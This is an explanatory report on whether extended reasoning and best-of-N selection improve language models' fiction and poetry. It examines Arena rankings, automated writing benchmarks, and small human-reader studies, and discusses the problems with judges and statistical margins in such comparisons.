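# Extended Reasoning and Best-of-N Selection in Creative Writing: Does More Computation Produce Better Fiction and Poetry?

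## How a model can spend more computation on a story, and who judges the result

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Developers use a great deal of computation to train the model, and they or their users can also spend more on each request, which researchers call test-time compute. Two ways of doing this are extended reasoning, in which the model writes a long stretch of working before its answer, and best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and a scorer keeps one. Both have greatly improved results in mathematics and programming. It is harder to say whether they help as much with fiction and poetry, partly because nobody can mark a short story right or wrong, so every result depends on who or what judged it.

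### One prompt, three procedures

Suppose a user asks a model for a story of about 750 words about a man who returns a library book forty years late. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts 100 tokens of English at roughly 75 words, so the finished story is about 1,000 tokens long. In the simplest procedure, the model generates only those 1,000 tokens. It chooses each word based on the ones before it, and if the third paragraph gives the ending away, it cannot go back and remove the giveaway.

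A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate thoughts before its answer. For the library book story, the model might first list reasons for the delay, choose a narrator, sketch the scenes and try a few opening lines. Users of OpenAI's models see only the story, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning, but they pay the same rate for hidden tokens as for visible ones. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, gives the length of the hidden part as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Some models let programmers set the reasoning effort, with none as the lowest setting.

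On a test of scientific ideas, another open-ended task, *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) recorded averages of about 5,000 to 6,000 reasoning tokens per answer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The versions with allowances above 16,000 tokens used slightly fewer than the version with an allowance of 16,000, so the allowance is a poor guide to how many tokens a model uses. If the library-book story took 5,000 to 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the model would generate six or seven times as much text as for the single draft.

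In best-of-N selection, the model writes N drafts for the same prompt independently, a scorer gives each draft a number, and the user receives the draft with the highest number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) writes the prompt as $x$, the drafts as $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, and the scores as $r(x, y_i)$. The drafts differ because the model chooses each word partly by chance. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used N = 16 for whole short stories. Sixteen drafts of the library-book story come to 16,000 tokens, of which the reader sees 1,000. The scorer also has to read all sixteen drafts, but this can take little computation if the scorer is small. *StoryAlign* used a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to write the stories and one with 8 billion to score them. Each additional draft raises the expected top score by less than the one before.

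A model can use both methods together. If it reasons for 5,000 or 6,000 tokens before each of sixteen drafts, it generates around 100,000 tokens for one 750-word story. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used a hybrid method, in which a model produced twenty edited versions of a single first draft and a scorer chose among them.

The two methods use the extra text differently. A long chain of thoughts is serial, so a later line can respond to an earlier one and correct it, whereas best-of-N produces its drafts in parallel, and no draft benefits from the other fifteen. Neither method changes the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers do change it, by training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. That computation happens once, before any request arrives. Experiments often combine fine-tuning with extra computation per request. The model that produced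 the twenty edits, for instance, had first been fine-tuned on edits by professional writers.

### What a check does for mathematics

The gains in mathematics are very large. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. With thinking off it scored 20.9%, and with thinking on, 67.3%. These were the same model weights under different instructions, which makes the comparison unusually clean. (For some other models the nearest available comparison is between two separately released versions, one that reasons at length and one that does not.)

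Selecting among many attempts can raise scores further. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the early reasoning model o1, reports that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised the score to 83%, and using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. In programming, a version of o1 wrote many candidate solutions to the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics and could submit fifty for each. OpenAI used test cases and a learned scorer to choose the fifty, and the model earned 213 points, compared with the 156 it would have earned if they had been chosen at random.

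Both methods depend on being able to check an answer. While reasoning, a model can put a value back into an equation, find that the two sides are not equal, and try another approach. Liu and colleagues call these habits answer verification and backtracking, and found that both contribute substantially to correct answers in mathematics, although another language model did the labelling. Checking also helps during training, because developers can automatically reward a model for right answers over a huge number of problems, which strengthens the habits that lead to them. Selection depends on checking most directly, since one correct solution among a thousand is useful only if something can recognize it.

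Recognizing a correct answer is not easy even in mathematics. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) splits success into the chance that a correct candidate exists and the chance that the selector picks it. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, repeated sampling from the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote over the samples stayed near 43%. For more than half the problems, then, the model produced a right answer that the vote did not select. A perfect checker would close that gap, but the selector, unlike whoever grades the results, has no answer key.

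For the library-book story there is no key at all, for the model in mid-draft, for the scorer or for the researcher who writes up the experiment. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, puts the contrast in formal terms. Let $X$ be the prompt and $Y$ the text that the task calls for. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling

$$R^* = \frac{I(X;Y)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about $Y$ and $I(X;Y)$ is the part of it that the prompt removes. The shortfall, $1 - R^*$, has two components: one that more information could remove, and one that no information could, because it turns on the reader's taste or the cultural moment. Arithmetic and formal proofs have neither component. Medical diagnosis has only the first, since further tests can in principle settle the matter. Creative writing has the second, and Majumdar classes it as unverifiable.

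This account explains well why nobody has built a checker for stories, but it proves less than it may seem to. The formula assumes that a story has one target text, when many different library-book stories could please the same reader. A ceiling below 1 also doesn't show how far below it current models are, and there may be plenty of room for extra computation to help.

Some faults in a story can also be checked. Liu and colleagues separate matters of taste from faults such as repetition, factual errors and failure to follow the request. If a draft runs to 2,000 words instead of 750, or the librarian dies in one scene and stamps the book in the next, a second look would catch the error. Reasoning could plausibly help with such errors even if it didn't improve the prose.

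The dependence on a check also matters for safety testing. Developers and governments test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and they want to know how much more a model could do with more computation later. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model it tested could complete one particular simulated cyberattack with fewer than 30 million tokens. A score that is still rising when the test stops is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses the "safety buffer" that developers leave for improvements after testing, and notes that reasoning models make such improvements easier to scale. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes reporting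 performance as a curve against computation instead of a single number. But more computation does not always help much. AISI notes that every model levelled off within the amount of computation it usually gets on HealthBench, a healthcare test, and suggests that gains are strongest where a model can check its own work.

### Judges and measures

A best-of-N experiment on fiction needs a judge at two points. The first judge picks the best draft, and the second decides whether that draft is better than an ordinary single draft. If the same AI system does both jobs, the second verdict is close to worthless, because the draft was chosen for scoring highest with that system.

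A small measured gain is therefore hard to interpret. The sixteen drafts may have been about equally good, so the choice among them could not matter. The scorer may have missed one excellent draft. Or it may have picked that draft and the readers disagreed about it, since people differ on what makes a story good. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar point about tests in general, that a result showing no gain can mean either that computation does not help or that the test's setup hid the gain.

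The experiments use four kinds of judge. Expert readers have professional or graduate training in writing or literature. They are slow and expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited nine writers through leading American graduate writing programmes and paid 100 dollars for every ten sets of three passages ranked. At that rate, getting three opinions on each of 100 sets costs about 3,000 dollars. Lay readers have no such training. Researchers can gather thousands of their judgments by recruiting them online or collecting votes already cast on a website. Lay readers do not always prefer the same texts as experts.

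A reward model is trained on human preferences to score a text or pick the better of two, but the preference data does not always come from people comparing texts. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained theirs on about 1,000 AI-written passages, each paired with a professional's edit of it, on the reasonable assumption that the edited version was better. Xia and colleagues assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories but ranked only about 6,000 of them by how many people read each story. For about 40,000 more, they assumed either that a human original is better than a machine's rewriting of it, or that a model continues a story better when it has access to the human original. They checked each assumption on only 20 samples, and used a language model to label the remaining pairs.

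An AI judge is a general language model that researchers prompt, but don't specially train, to score or compare texts. It is the easiest judge to set up, and it can give reasons for its verdicts. Many published results on creative writing come from AI judges alone.

Researchers mostly test a judge by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it picks the text that human readers preferred from a pair. Guessing gives 50%. Chakrabarty and colleagues assembled 4,729 pairs from five earlier collections, four labelled by experts and one by an online crowd, so a judge's score can depend on whose preferences count as correct. Xia and colleagues have the judge pick the preferred story from four, where guessing gives 25%. A score of 60% is therefore a much better result on the second test than on the first.

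Average rank measures the texts rather than the judge. Readers rank several versions from best to worst, and the researcher averages the positions each version received. With three versions, one that every reader put first would average 1, and if readers ranked at random, all three would average about 2. The average shows which version readers preferred, but not whether any of them was good.

Rubric scores are meant to supply that missing scale. A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge, nearly always an AI, marks the text against each one. For their training prompts, Liu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write two lists per prompt, one on whether the text meets the request and one on general qualities such as fluency, completeness and creativity. To validate the scores, they showed three human experts the AI judges' marks and reasoning on 100 cases, and the experts agreed with about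 90% of the evaluations. This test is weaker than it sounds because the experts saw the AI's verdict and only had to find it acceptable, whereas pairwise accuracy compares the judge with choices that people made on their own.

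## Human votes on reasoning models, from o1-preview to the 2026 Arena rankings

When OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it also had human trainers compare anonymous answers from two models to hard, open-ended prompts in many fields. One model was o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the other was GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, which answered without a long chain of thought. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. OpenAI took the language results as a sign that the model did not suit every use.

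This is weak evidence about fiction. OpenAI's text does not name the language tasks or give the number of trainers, and the win rates appear only in a chart. "Not preferred" could mean a tie or a clear loss. The two models also differed in their training, so even a clear preference for GPT-4o's prose would not show that reasoning was the cause.

Visitors to Arena's website have since judged the same models. The creative-writing ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November covers 425 models and is based on about 1.5 million votes. o1-preview ranks 169th, ahead of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (203rd) and the August 2024 version (216th). These voters do not seem to have found o1-preview's creative writing worse than GPT-4o's.

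The order is reversed for the smaller models of the same period. In creative writing, o1-mini ranks 273rd, behind GPT-4o mini at 256th. In the ranking for all text prompts that Arena (2026) published on 18 November, o1-mini is ahead at 243rd, with GPT-4o mini at 272nd. In October 2024, Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* already described o1-mini as strong in mathematics and weak in creative writing. How much these rankings matter depends on how Arena turns votes into ratings.

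### From votes to ratings

Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets anyone compare language models. According to Contrary Research, a user types a prompt, receives answers from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, declares a tie or calls both bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The user can then continue the conversation with two newly drawn models, which both receive the winning answer as context if there was a clear winner. LMArena (2025) found that about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Someone who builds a story turn by turn may therefore be comparing two continuations of a chapter that a third model wrote.

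Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, a standard way of turning paired comparisons into a single scale. Each language model gets a rating $R$, and the method assumes that model A beats model B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}, \qquad d = R_A - R_B.$$

The fit finds the ratings that make the observed votes most probable. Even if two models were never paired, the fit can compare them through opponents they share.

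An 8-point rating gap gives the higher-rated model a win rate of about 51%, and a 100-point gap about 64%. The leader in creative writing, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, has a rating of 1,525. Claude Opus 4.7 without a high-effort setting is fifteenth with 1,482. With that 43-point gap, voters would choose the leader over the fifteenth-placed model about 56% of the time.

Only the differences between Arena ratings are meaningful. In 2025 LMArena fixed the rating of an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and measured every other model from there, so nobody can tell from a rating of 1,500 whether a model's stories are good.

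Disagreement among readers also shrinks the gaps in ratings. Suppose half of the voters love the tightly plotted stories a model writes after long reasoning, and the other half find them stiff and prefer the ones it writes without it. The two versions would get the same rating, as they would if nobody could tell them apart, even though every voter has a strong preference.

Arena corrects its ratings for several biases. Voters tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers, so a procedure called style control estimates the effect of length and formatting separately from the effect of content. LLM Reference, a site that tracks the ratings, lists style control as the default view. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two further corrections, introduced in May 2026 for votes from ordinary chat sessions. One offsets a preference for the answer on the left, and the other offsets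 an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Arena also removes votes from users whose voting looks statistically abnormal.

The adjustment for length is the problematic one for fiction. If reasoning leads a model to write longer stories, and readers prefer them for what the extra paragraphs contain, style control may attribute part of that preference to length alone.

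### One model at two settings

Arena lists many models twice, once with a label such as "thinking", "reasoning" or "high" and once without. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a site that charts the ratings over time, treats such entries as the same model in different modes. Comparing the two entries comes much closer to isolating the effect of reasoning than comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o does.

In the creative-writing ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 scores 1,489 points at high effort and 1,482 without it, a 7-point gap that corresponds to a win rate of 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1,498 at high effort. Its version without high effort is not among the top fifteen, so it scores at most 1,482, which makes the gap at least 16 points and the win rate at least 52%. In the ranking for all text prompts, which includes mathematics and code, the gaps are 7 points for Opus 4.7 (1,501 against 1,494) and 6 for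 Opus 4.6 (1,503 against 1,497). For these two models, the high setting seems to help creative writing at least as much as it helps text prompts overall.

Gaps of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. In the creative-writing table that Arena (2026) published on 3 March, the margin of error is about ±18 points for a model with 1,100 votes, ±9 for one with 5,000, and ±6 at best. Margins were similar in October, when LLM Reference recorded a 95% interval of about ±9 for a model with 4,403 votes in the overall ranking. If two ratings have equal margins and independent errors, the margin on the gap between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 13 points for two models with 5,000 votes each and 8.5 for two models at ±6.

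The 7-point gap between the versions of Opus 4.7 is within even the smaller of these margins. The gap for Opus 4.6 would be outside the margin if each version had 5,000 votes, but well within it at 1,100. Precise scores are harder to get in this category because it receives only about a sixth of the votes for all text prompts, which Arena (2026) counted at 9.2 million on 22 November.

Because single pairs are so uncertain, the table covers seventeen models. It gives each model's place in both November rankings, with thinking on (or set to high) and in the plain version.

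| Model | Creative writing, on | Creative writing, off | All text, on | All text, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | below 15 | 7 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 33 | 45 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 37 | 72 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57 | 63 | 82 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 95 | 124 | 149 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 141 | 166 | 182 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 | 157 | 185 | 203 |
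| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 104 | 73 | 102 |
| Grok 4.1 | 85 | 80 | 58 | 65 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 148 | 151 | 161 | 137 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113 | 140 | 143 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 147 | 107 | 142 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 134 | 102 | 125 | 132 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 132 | 117 | 130 | 127 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 206 | 185 | 190 | 179 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 222 | 168 | 199 | 165 |

The thinking version ranks higher in ten of the seventeen pairs for creative writing and in twelve for all text. A fair coin would give ten or more heads in seventeen tosses about 31% of the time, so the creative-writing count is no evidence of a general benefit.

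The pairs divide sharply by developer, though. Thinking comes out ahead for seven of Anthropic's eight models but only three of the other nine. Perhaps Anthropic trains its models to reason in a way that helps their prose. But one company's models have a lot in common, so the eight pairs are not independent tests, and a split found only after looking at the results deserves some suspicion.

Rankings also make the differences between models look bigger than they are. In the March table, 46 points separated 100th place from 150th. At that density, a ten-place lead is about 9 points, which corresponds to a 51% win rate. Even the forty-place lead of the plain DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus over its thinking version would be roughly 37 points, or a 55% win rate.

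DeepSeek's rankings show how unstable the order can be. The thinking version of V3.1 ranks 27 places above the non-thinking version, but with Terminus, an update of the same model, the thinking version ranks 40 places below. Reasoning may have become worse for stories between the two releases, but too few votes is a more likely cause. In March, two of DeepSeek's entries had fewer than 500 votes each and margins of error of ±27.

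A second ranking built on human votes gives a similar result. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system that occasionally interrupts people's ordinary chats and asks them to compare their current model's answer with one from a randomly chosen rival. It too uses a Bradley–Terry fit, with corrections for length, formatting and loading time. The loading-time correction matters here because a model that reasons first usually takes longer to answer, and impatient voters might mark it down for that. Even with the correction, models with extended thinking did not consistently beat their counterparts without it. The result covers chat in general, not fiction specifically.

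The gaps might also be small because the high setting adds little reasoning, in which case longer reasoning could still help. Arena lists a median cost per task of 6 cents for Opus 4.7 at either setting, and for Opus 4.6 it lists 7 cents at high effort and 6 cents without. If these figures include hidden tokens, the difference in reasoning on a typical prompt is very small. The costs are the same in both rankings, so they probably describe text prompts of every kind, and the models could reason more when asked for a story. Still, many of these votes may compare a story written after no planning with one written after a few sentences of it, which would make them weak evidence about what 5,000 tokens of planning could do.

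### High effort at the top of the table

The top of the ranking alone gives a different impression, as thirteen of the first fifteen places in creative writing belong to models labelled High, xHigh or Max. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a guide to the overall ranking, described a similar pattern under the heading "Thinking Models Dominate" when six of the top twelve entries were thinking models. This pattern appears to rule out the possibility that long reasoning badly damages a model's fiction, since models running at high effort would then be unlikely to hold most of the top places.

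High-effort models will fill the top places in Arena's text ranking whether or not the effort improves their stories, because most strong new models enter only at high settings. Arena's changelog lists Claude Opus 4.8, in June 2026, as the last Anthropic model to join the ranking both with and without thinking. Claude Opus 5 followed in July at high and maximum effort, and Claude Opus 5.5 in September at high effort alone.

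A high effort setting does not guarantee a place in the top fifteen for creative writing. Neither version of Opus 5 is in that group, though the older Opus 4.6 is seventh. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, which joined the rankings in September, is also outside the top fifteen.

Models in the ranking also differ in size, training data, fine-tuning and age, and these differences can easily matter more than how long a model reasons. Opus 4.5 without thinking ranks 33rd, well above Opus 4.1 with thinking, at 57th. Opus 4.1 without thinking ranks 63rd, above its predecessor, Opus 4, with thinking, at 74th. GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from February 2025 that does not reason at length, ranks 71st, while GPT-5 at high effort, released six months later, ranks 163rd.

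Anthropic's Fable models allow a rough comparison of token use and creative writing scores near the top of the rankings. Fable 5 at high effort has 1,501 points in creative writing and costs 14 cents for the median task. Its successor, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, has 1,492 points and costs 46 cents. Arena lists the same price per token for both, so the newer model apparently used about three times as many tokens without scoring higher. Fable 5.2, also at maximum effort, then took first place at 24 cents. Each release changed the model along with the number of tokens, so the effect of the tokens can't be isolated from these figures.

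When Arena compared its category rankings in 2024, all the correlations were fairly high, although the creative-writing ranking differed more from the technical rankings than those did from one another. Improving a model's general ability will therefore tend to raise its creative-writing rank. If the same release also reasons for longer, it is impossible to tell from the ranking how much each change contributed.

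### Who votes, and on what

Arena's voters chose to visit a website for comparing language models, and they may not resemble readers of novels or poetry magazines. Arena does not screen them for literary training, so the ranking mostly reflects the taste of non-experts. In mid-2025 they wrote prompts in more than a hundred languages, with slightly more than half in English. A model could therefore rise in the ranking by writing better Chinese or Russian verse without improving in English.

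Most of the prompts are short. Arena reported in 2024 that only about 10% of all prompts exceeded 500 tokens, or roughly 375 words. A detailed brief gives a model many more requirements to check while it reasons than a one-line request for a poem about autumn. Detailed briefs may have become more common since May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from ordinary chat sessions, which have more conversation history and tend to include longer, harder requests.

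The category also includes much more than stories and poems. Arena uses a checklist to judge whether a prompt calls for originality, emotional or artistic expression, or an unusual point of view. A request for a sarcastic thank-you email qualifies, but a request for an ordinary one does not. Jokes, explanations of memes and philosophical questions can also qualify.

Arena has millions of prompts to sort, so it uses a language model to label them. A stronger model gave the same label to only two thirds of the prompts that Arena's first labeller marked as creative writing. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that 88% of a later labeller's creative-writing labels matched the reference labels, which were those shared by at least two of four large models. The later labeller still missed about 14% of the prompts that belonged in the category. Neither test used human judgments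 of what counted as creative writing, although Arena recommends checking the reference labels manually.

Reasoning probably helps some of these tasks more than others. Explaining why a meme is funny or working through a philosophical puzzle is somewhat similar to the problems on which reasoning models do best. Gains on such tasks would raise a model's creative-writing score even if its short stories stayed the same, and could hide a decline in the quality of those stories.

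## The same models with thinking switched on and off

Arena's voters judge models on their own prompts, and many of the answers they see may follow only a few sentences of reasoning. A laboratory test can use the same prompts for both settings and leave plenty of room for reasoning. Liu and colleagues ran such a test as the pilot study for *R2-Write*, with two sets of writing tasks and two sets of mathematics problems.

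WritingBench has more than 1,200 tasks, and a language model trained as a critic marks each answer on five criteria. HelloBench consists of prompts for five kinds of long text, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked the answers. The mathematics sets, MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, have answer keys. Each table cell gives the scores out of 100 with thinking off and then on. The percentage in brackets is the gain as a share of the points missed with thinking off.

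| Models compared | WritingBench | HelloBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B at two settings | 71.2 → 71.8 (2%) | 71.9 → 72.2 (1%) | 86.8 → 96.4 (73%) | 20.9 → 67.3 (59%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking releases | 78.2 → 79.1 (4%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (3%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (79%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 78.8 → 79.0 (1%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (3%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (85%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (78%) |

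Only the Qwen3-8B row compares a model with itself. The Instruct and Thinking releases of Qwen3-30B-A3B are separate models, and so are the two from DeepSeek. (V3.1 has a thinking mode of its own, so a cleaner comparison was possible.)

Liu and colleagues express each gain as a percentage of the starting score, which for Qwen3-8B comes to 0.8% on WritingBench and 221.5% on AIME. This exaggerates the contrast, because a score of 20.9 can triple while a score of 71.2 cannot rise by even half. On MATH-500 the same calculation gives just 11.1%, although thinking removed nearly three quarters of the model's errors. A fairer measure divides the gain by the distance left to 100:

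$$\frac{s_{\text{on}} - s_{\text{off}}}{100 - s_{\text{off}}}$$

For Qwen3-8B, this is 0.6/28.8, or 2%, on WritingBench and 46.4/79.1, or 59%, on AIME. By this measure, mathematics gains about 28 times as much as writing, rather than 277 times.

This measure also has a weakness. A score of 100 on AIME means that every answer is right, but on WritingBench it requires the critic to give top marks on every criterion of every task, which may never happen however good the writing is. The best model that Liu and colleagues tested, GPT-5, scored 85.87. Qwen3-8B's gain is still only 4% of the distance to that score.

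All six writing differences favour thinking, so they are probably not pure chance. But a judge's slight preference for something superficial, such as a slightly longer text, could easily produce a half-point difference. The averages could also hide a real gain or loss in stories, because WritingBench includes business, legal and technical writing, and HelloBench includes summaries and answers to questions.

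### Planning without checking

To find out why the gains were so small, Liu and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label five behaviors in the reasoning traces (the written-out thoughts) of three reasoning models: checking an answer, backtracking, setting subgoals, working backwards from the goal, and summarizing progress. Claude also judged whether each instance helped, using the answer key for mathematics and the scoring criteria for writing.

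On WritingBench, the models mostly set subgoals and rarely did the checking and backtracking that help them in mathematics. For the library-book story, a model working this way would choose a narrator, list the scenes and then write, without trying an opening and discarding it.

This fits the small gains well, but it doesn't prove that more checking would improve a story. A model may seldom check its fiction because it has little to check it against. Liu and colleagues later trained models to reflect and revise, which tests more directly whether checking helps.

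The way developers train these models may also explain the missing habit. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team's first reasoning examples came from mathematics, code, logic and science. The team removed requests for general text generation because it could not easily verify the answers. It then used rewards to train the model on 3,995 problems whose answers could be checked. Creative writing appears later, in the training data for the non-thinking mode. A final stage covered more than twenty kinds of task in both modes, so the thinking mode got some practice on open-ended requests, but only after it had learned to reason on problems with right answers.

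### A larger gain for the same model

The Qwen team also tested eight sizes of Qwen3 with thinking off and on, using the same weights for both, and its results are much more favourable to thinking. The table gives the scores on Creative Writing v3, another automatically scored benchmark, and on WritingBench, converted here from a ten-point scale. The last column gives the scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as using a given keyword.

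| Model | Creative Writing v3 | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.4 → 84.6 | 77.0 → 80.3 | 83.2 → 83.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.3 → 81.0 | 75.4 → 79.0 | 83.2 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.1 → 79.1 | 72.2 → 77.0 | 83.7 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.1 → 80.3 | 72.4 → 78.0 | 84.8 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5 → 75.0 | 71.5 → 75.9 | 83.0 → 85.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.6 → 61.1 | 68.5 → 73.5 | 81.2 → 81.9 |
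| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.6 → 48.0 | 65.4 → 70.2 | 68.2 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.4 → 30.6 | 51.3 → 56.1 | 54.5 → 59.2 |

Thinking raises both writing scores at every model size. For Qwen3-8B it adds 4.4 points on WritingBench, about seven times the gain Liu and colleagues found with the same model and benchmark. The two teams' AIME scores for this model are identical, and their MATH-500 scores are within a point of each other. Their WritingBench scores with thinking off are also close, at 71.5 and 71.2, so the difference in gains comes mostly from the scores with thinking on.

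Different sampling settings may be the cause. The Qwen team penalized words that had already appeared, to get more varied text, while Liu and colleagues list no such penalty. But the Qwen team applied the penalty in both modes, so it could explain the difference only if it mattered more after a long chain of thoughts. The teams may also have used different judges. The measured benefit for writing seems to depend heavily on details of the set-up, since it is 2% of the remaining distance in one test and 15% in the other.

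The "off" setting may not remove all the reasoning, either. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) examines how models "keep thinking when told not to", using three sizes of Qwen3 and one DeepSeek model. Of the 600 outputs in its human review, 402 had some text before the answer. If a model with thinking off still writes a short plan before its story, the test will understate the effect of planning.

A more basic problem is that every writing score so far comes from an automatic judge, which may have missed a real benefit. The WritingBench critic can certainly register large differences, since it gave Qwen3-8B 83.8 after the further training that Liu and colleagues devised. That doesn't show that it notices what readers care about. A rising score is just as ambiguous, because the judge may like something in the new texts that readers do not. Arena's voters placed the thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B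 54 places below the plain version for creative writing, while the Qwen team's benchmarks put thinking ahead. (Arena's entries may be later releases of the model.)

### Tests with human readers

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports the most careful comparison by human readers. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of stories without knowing which model wrote which. They chose the better story in each pair, overall and on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and could not declare a tie.

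Twenty pairs compare DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3. The two share a base model and differ mainly in their later training. The other forty compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. GPT-5 adjusted its reasoning length automatically in half of these and ran at high effort in the rest. No pair compares the same model with thinking switched on and off.

R1 received 42.9% of the overall votes against V3. GPT-5 received 60.0% against GPT-4o when it set its own effort and 62.9% at high effort. All three 95% intervals include 50%, so readers may have had no real preference in any comparison. The September version of the paper gave narrower intervals that excluded 50% for GPT-5, so the evidence in its favour depends on the statistical method. GPT-5 is also a newer model that differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning.

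The two GPT-5 settings do share the same weights. At high effort, the model averaged 11,606 reasoning tokens per story, compared with 7,846 when it set its own effort. Its share of the vote rose by 2.9 points, or four votes in 140. The stories were only 400–600 words long, so even the lower average is roughly ten to fifteen times the length of the story. Reasoning of this length partly addresses the concern that Arena's voters rarely see the results of long reasoning. But a study of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between two such comparisons, and it did not include GPT-5 with reasoning off.

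The readers also disagreed with one another. Any two of them chose the same story overall only 51.9% of the time, barely more than chance. One reader preferred the reasoning models' stories in 80% of pairs and another in 36.7%. They do not seem to have chosen carelessly, because all seven agreed on three pairs, and most were consistent in which qualities swayed their overall choice. R1's stories won 61.4% of the votes for provoking emotion but only 39.3% for engagement. Reasoning training may therefore have changed the stories a good deal, even though the overall vote stayed near 50%.

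An AI judge in the same study picked the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs. If the judges behind the Qwen team's scores share this preference, much of the gain in those scores may reflect the preference rather than better writing. Such a preference would also make it less likely that the pilot study's scores were flat because its judge overlooked the benefits of reasoning.

The study also shows that an on/off test leaves out the effects of reasoning training, which can change a model's style whether or not it reasons before a particular story. In a model with a switch, that training has already shaped both settings, so they could score equally even if the training had improved or damaged the prose in both.

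In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), people compared chapters that a small model wrote with and without reasoning. The model had 7 billion parameters and no special training in reasoning about stories, and its task was to write the next chapter of a book. The chapters written after reasoning won 58.8% of the comparisons on plot, 52.9% on character, 61.1% on development and 66.7% on creativity. These percentages match totals of only 17 or 18 votes. With 18 votes, luck alone would produce a win rate of at least 66.7% about 12% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

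Li, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Readerly Dynamics*, studied how suspense or humour rises and falls through a text. They had GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-27B continue human-written stories and stand-up routines, and a smaller model scored each passage. Human comedians alternate set-ups and punchlines, whereas the models tended to put a punchline in nearly every passage. Extended thinking did not consistently bring the models closer to the human pattern. The scores broadly matched ratings from ten people, although differences of less than 10 points out of 100 were hard to distinguish.

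Li and colleagues did not ask people to compare the finished stories, because readers disagree so much that reliable results would have required too many judgments. The same difficulty probably helps explain why so few tests of thinking use human judges.

### Demands that can be checked

If reasoning helps mainly by catching errors, it should help most with requirements that need no literary judgment, such as a set length, a required word or a rhyme scheme. Thinking raised IFEval scores at all eight sizes of Qwen3, which gives this some support, but the gains were only 0.2 to 4.7 points and the test is not specific to creative writing.

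Length is a clear exception. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives results for LengthCtrl, an internal test that scores how closely a piece of creative writing matches a target length. Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with thinking off and 73.5 with thinking on. The most likely reason is again the training. Before the team added the non-thinking mode, with its creative-writing examples, the thinking model scored 62.6 on this test. That stage of training raised its score to 70.6, while the new non-thinking mode started at 84.9. Planning may also help little here, since a model can plan for 750 words and still fail to track the length as it writes.

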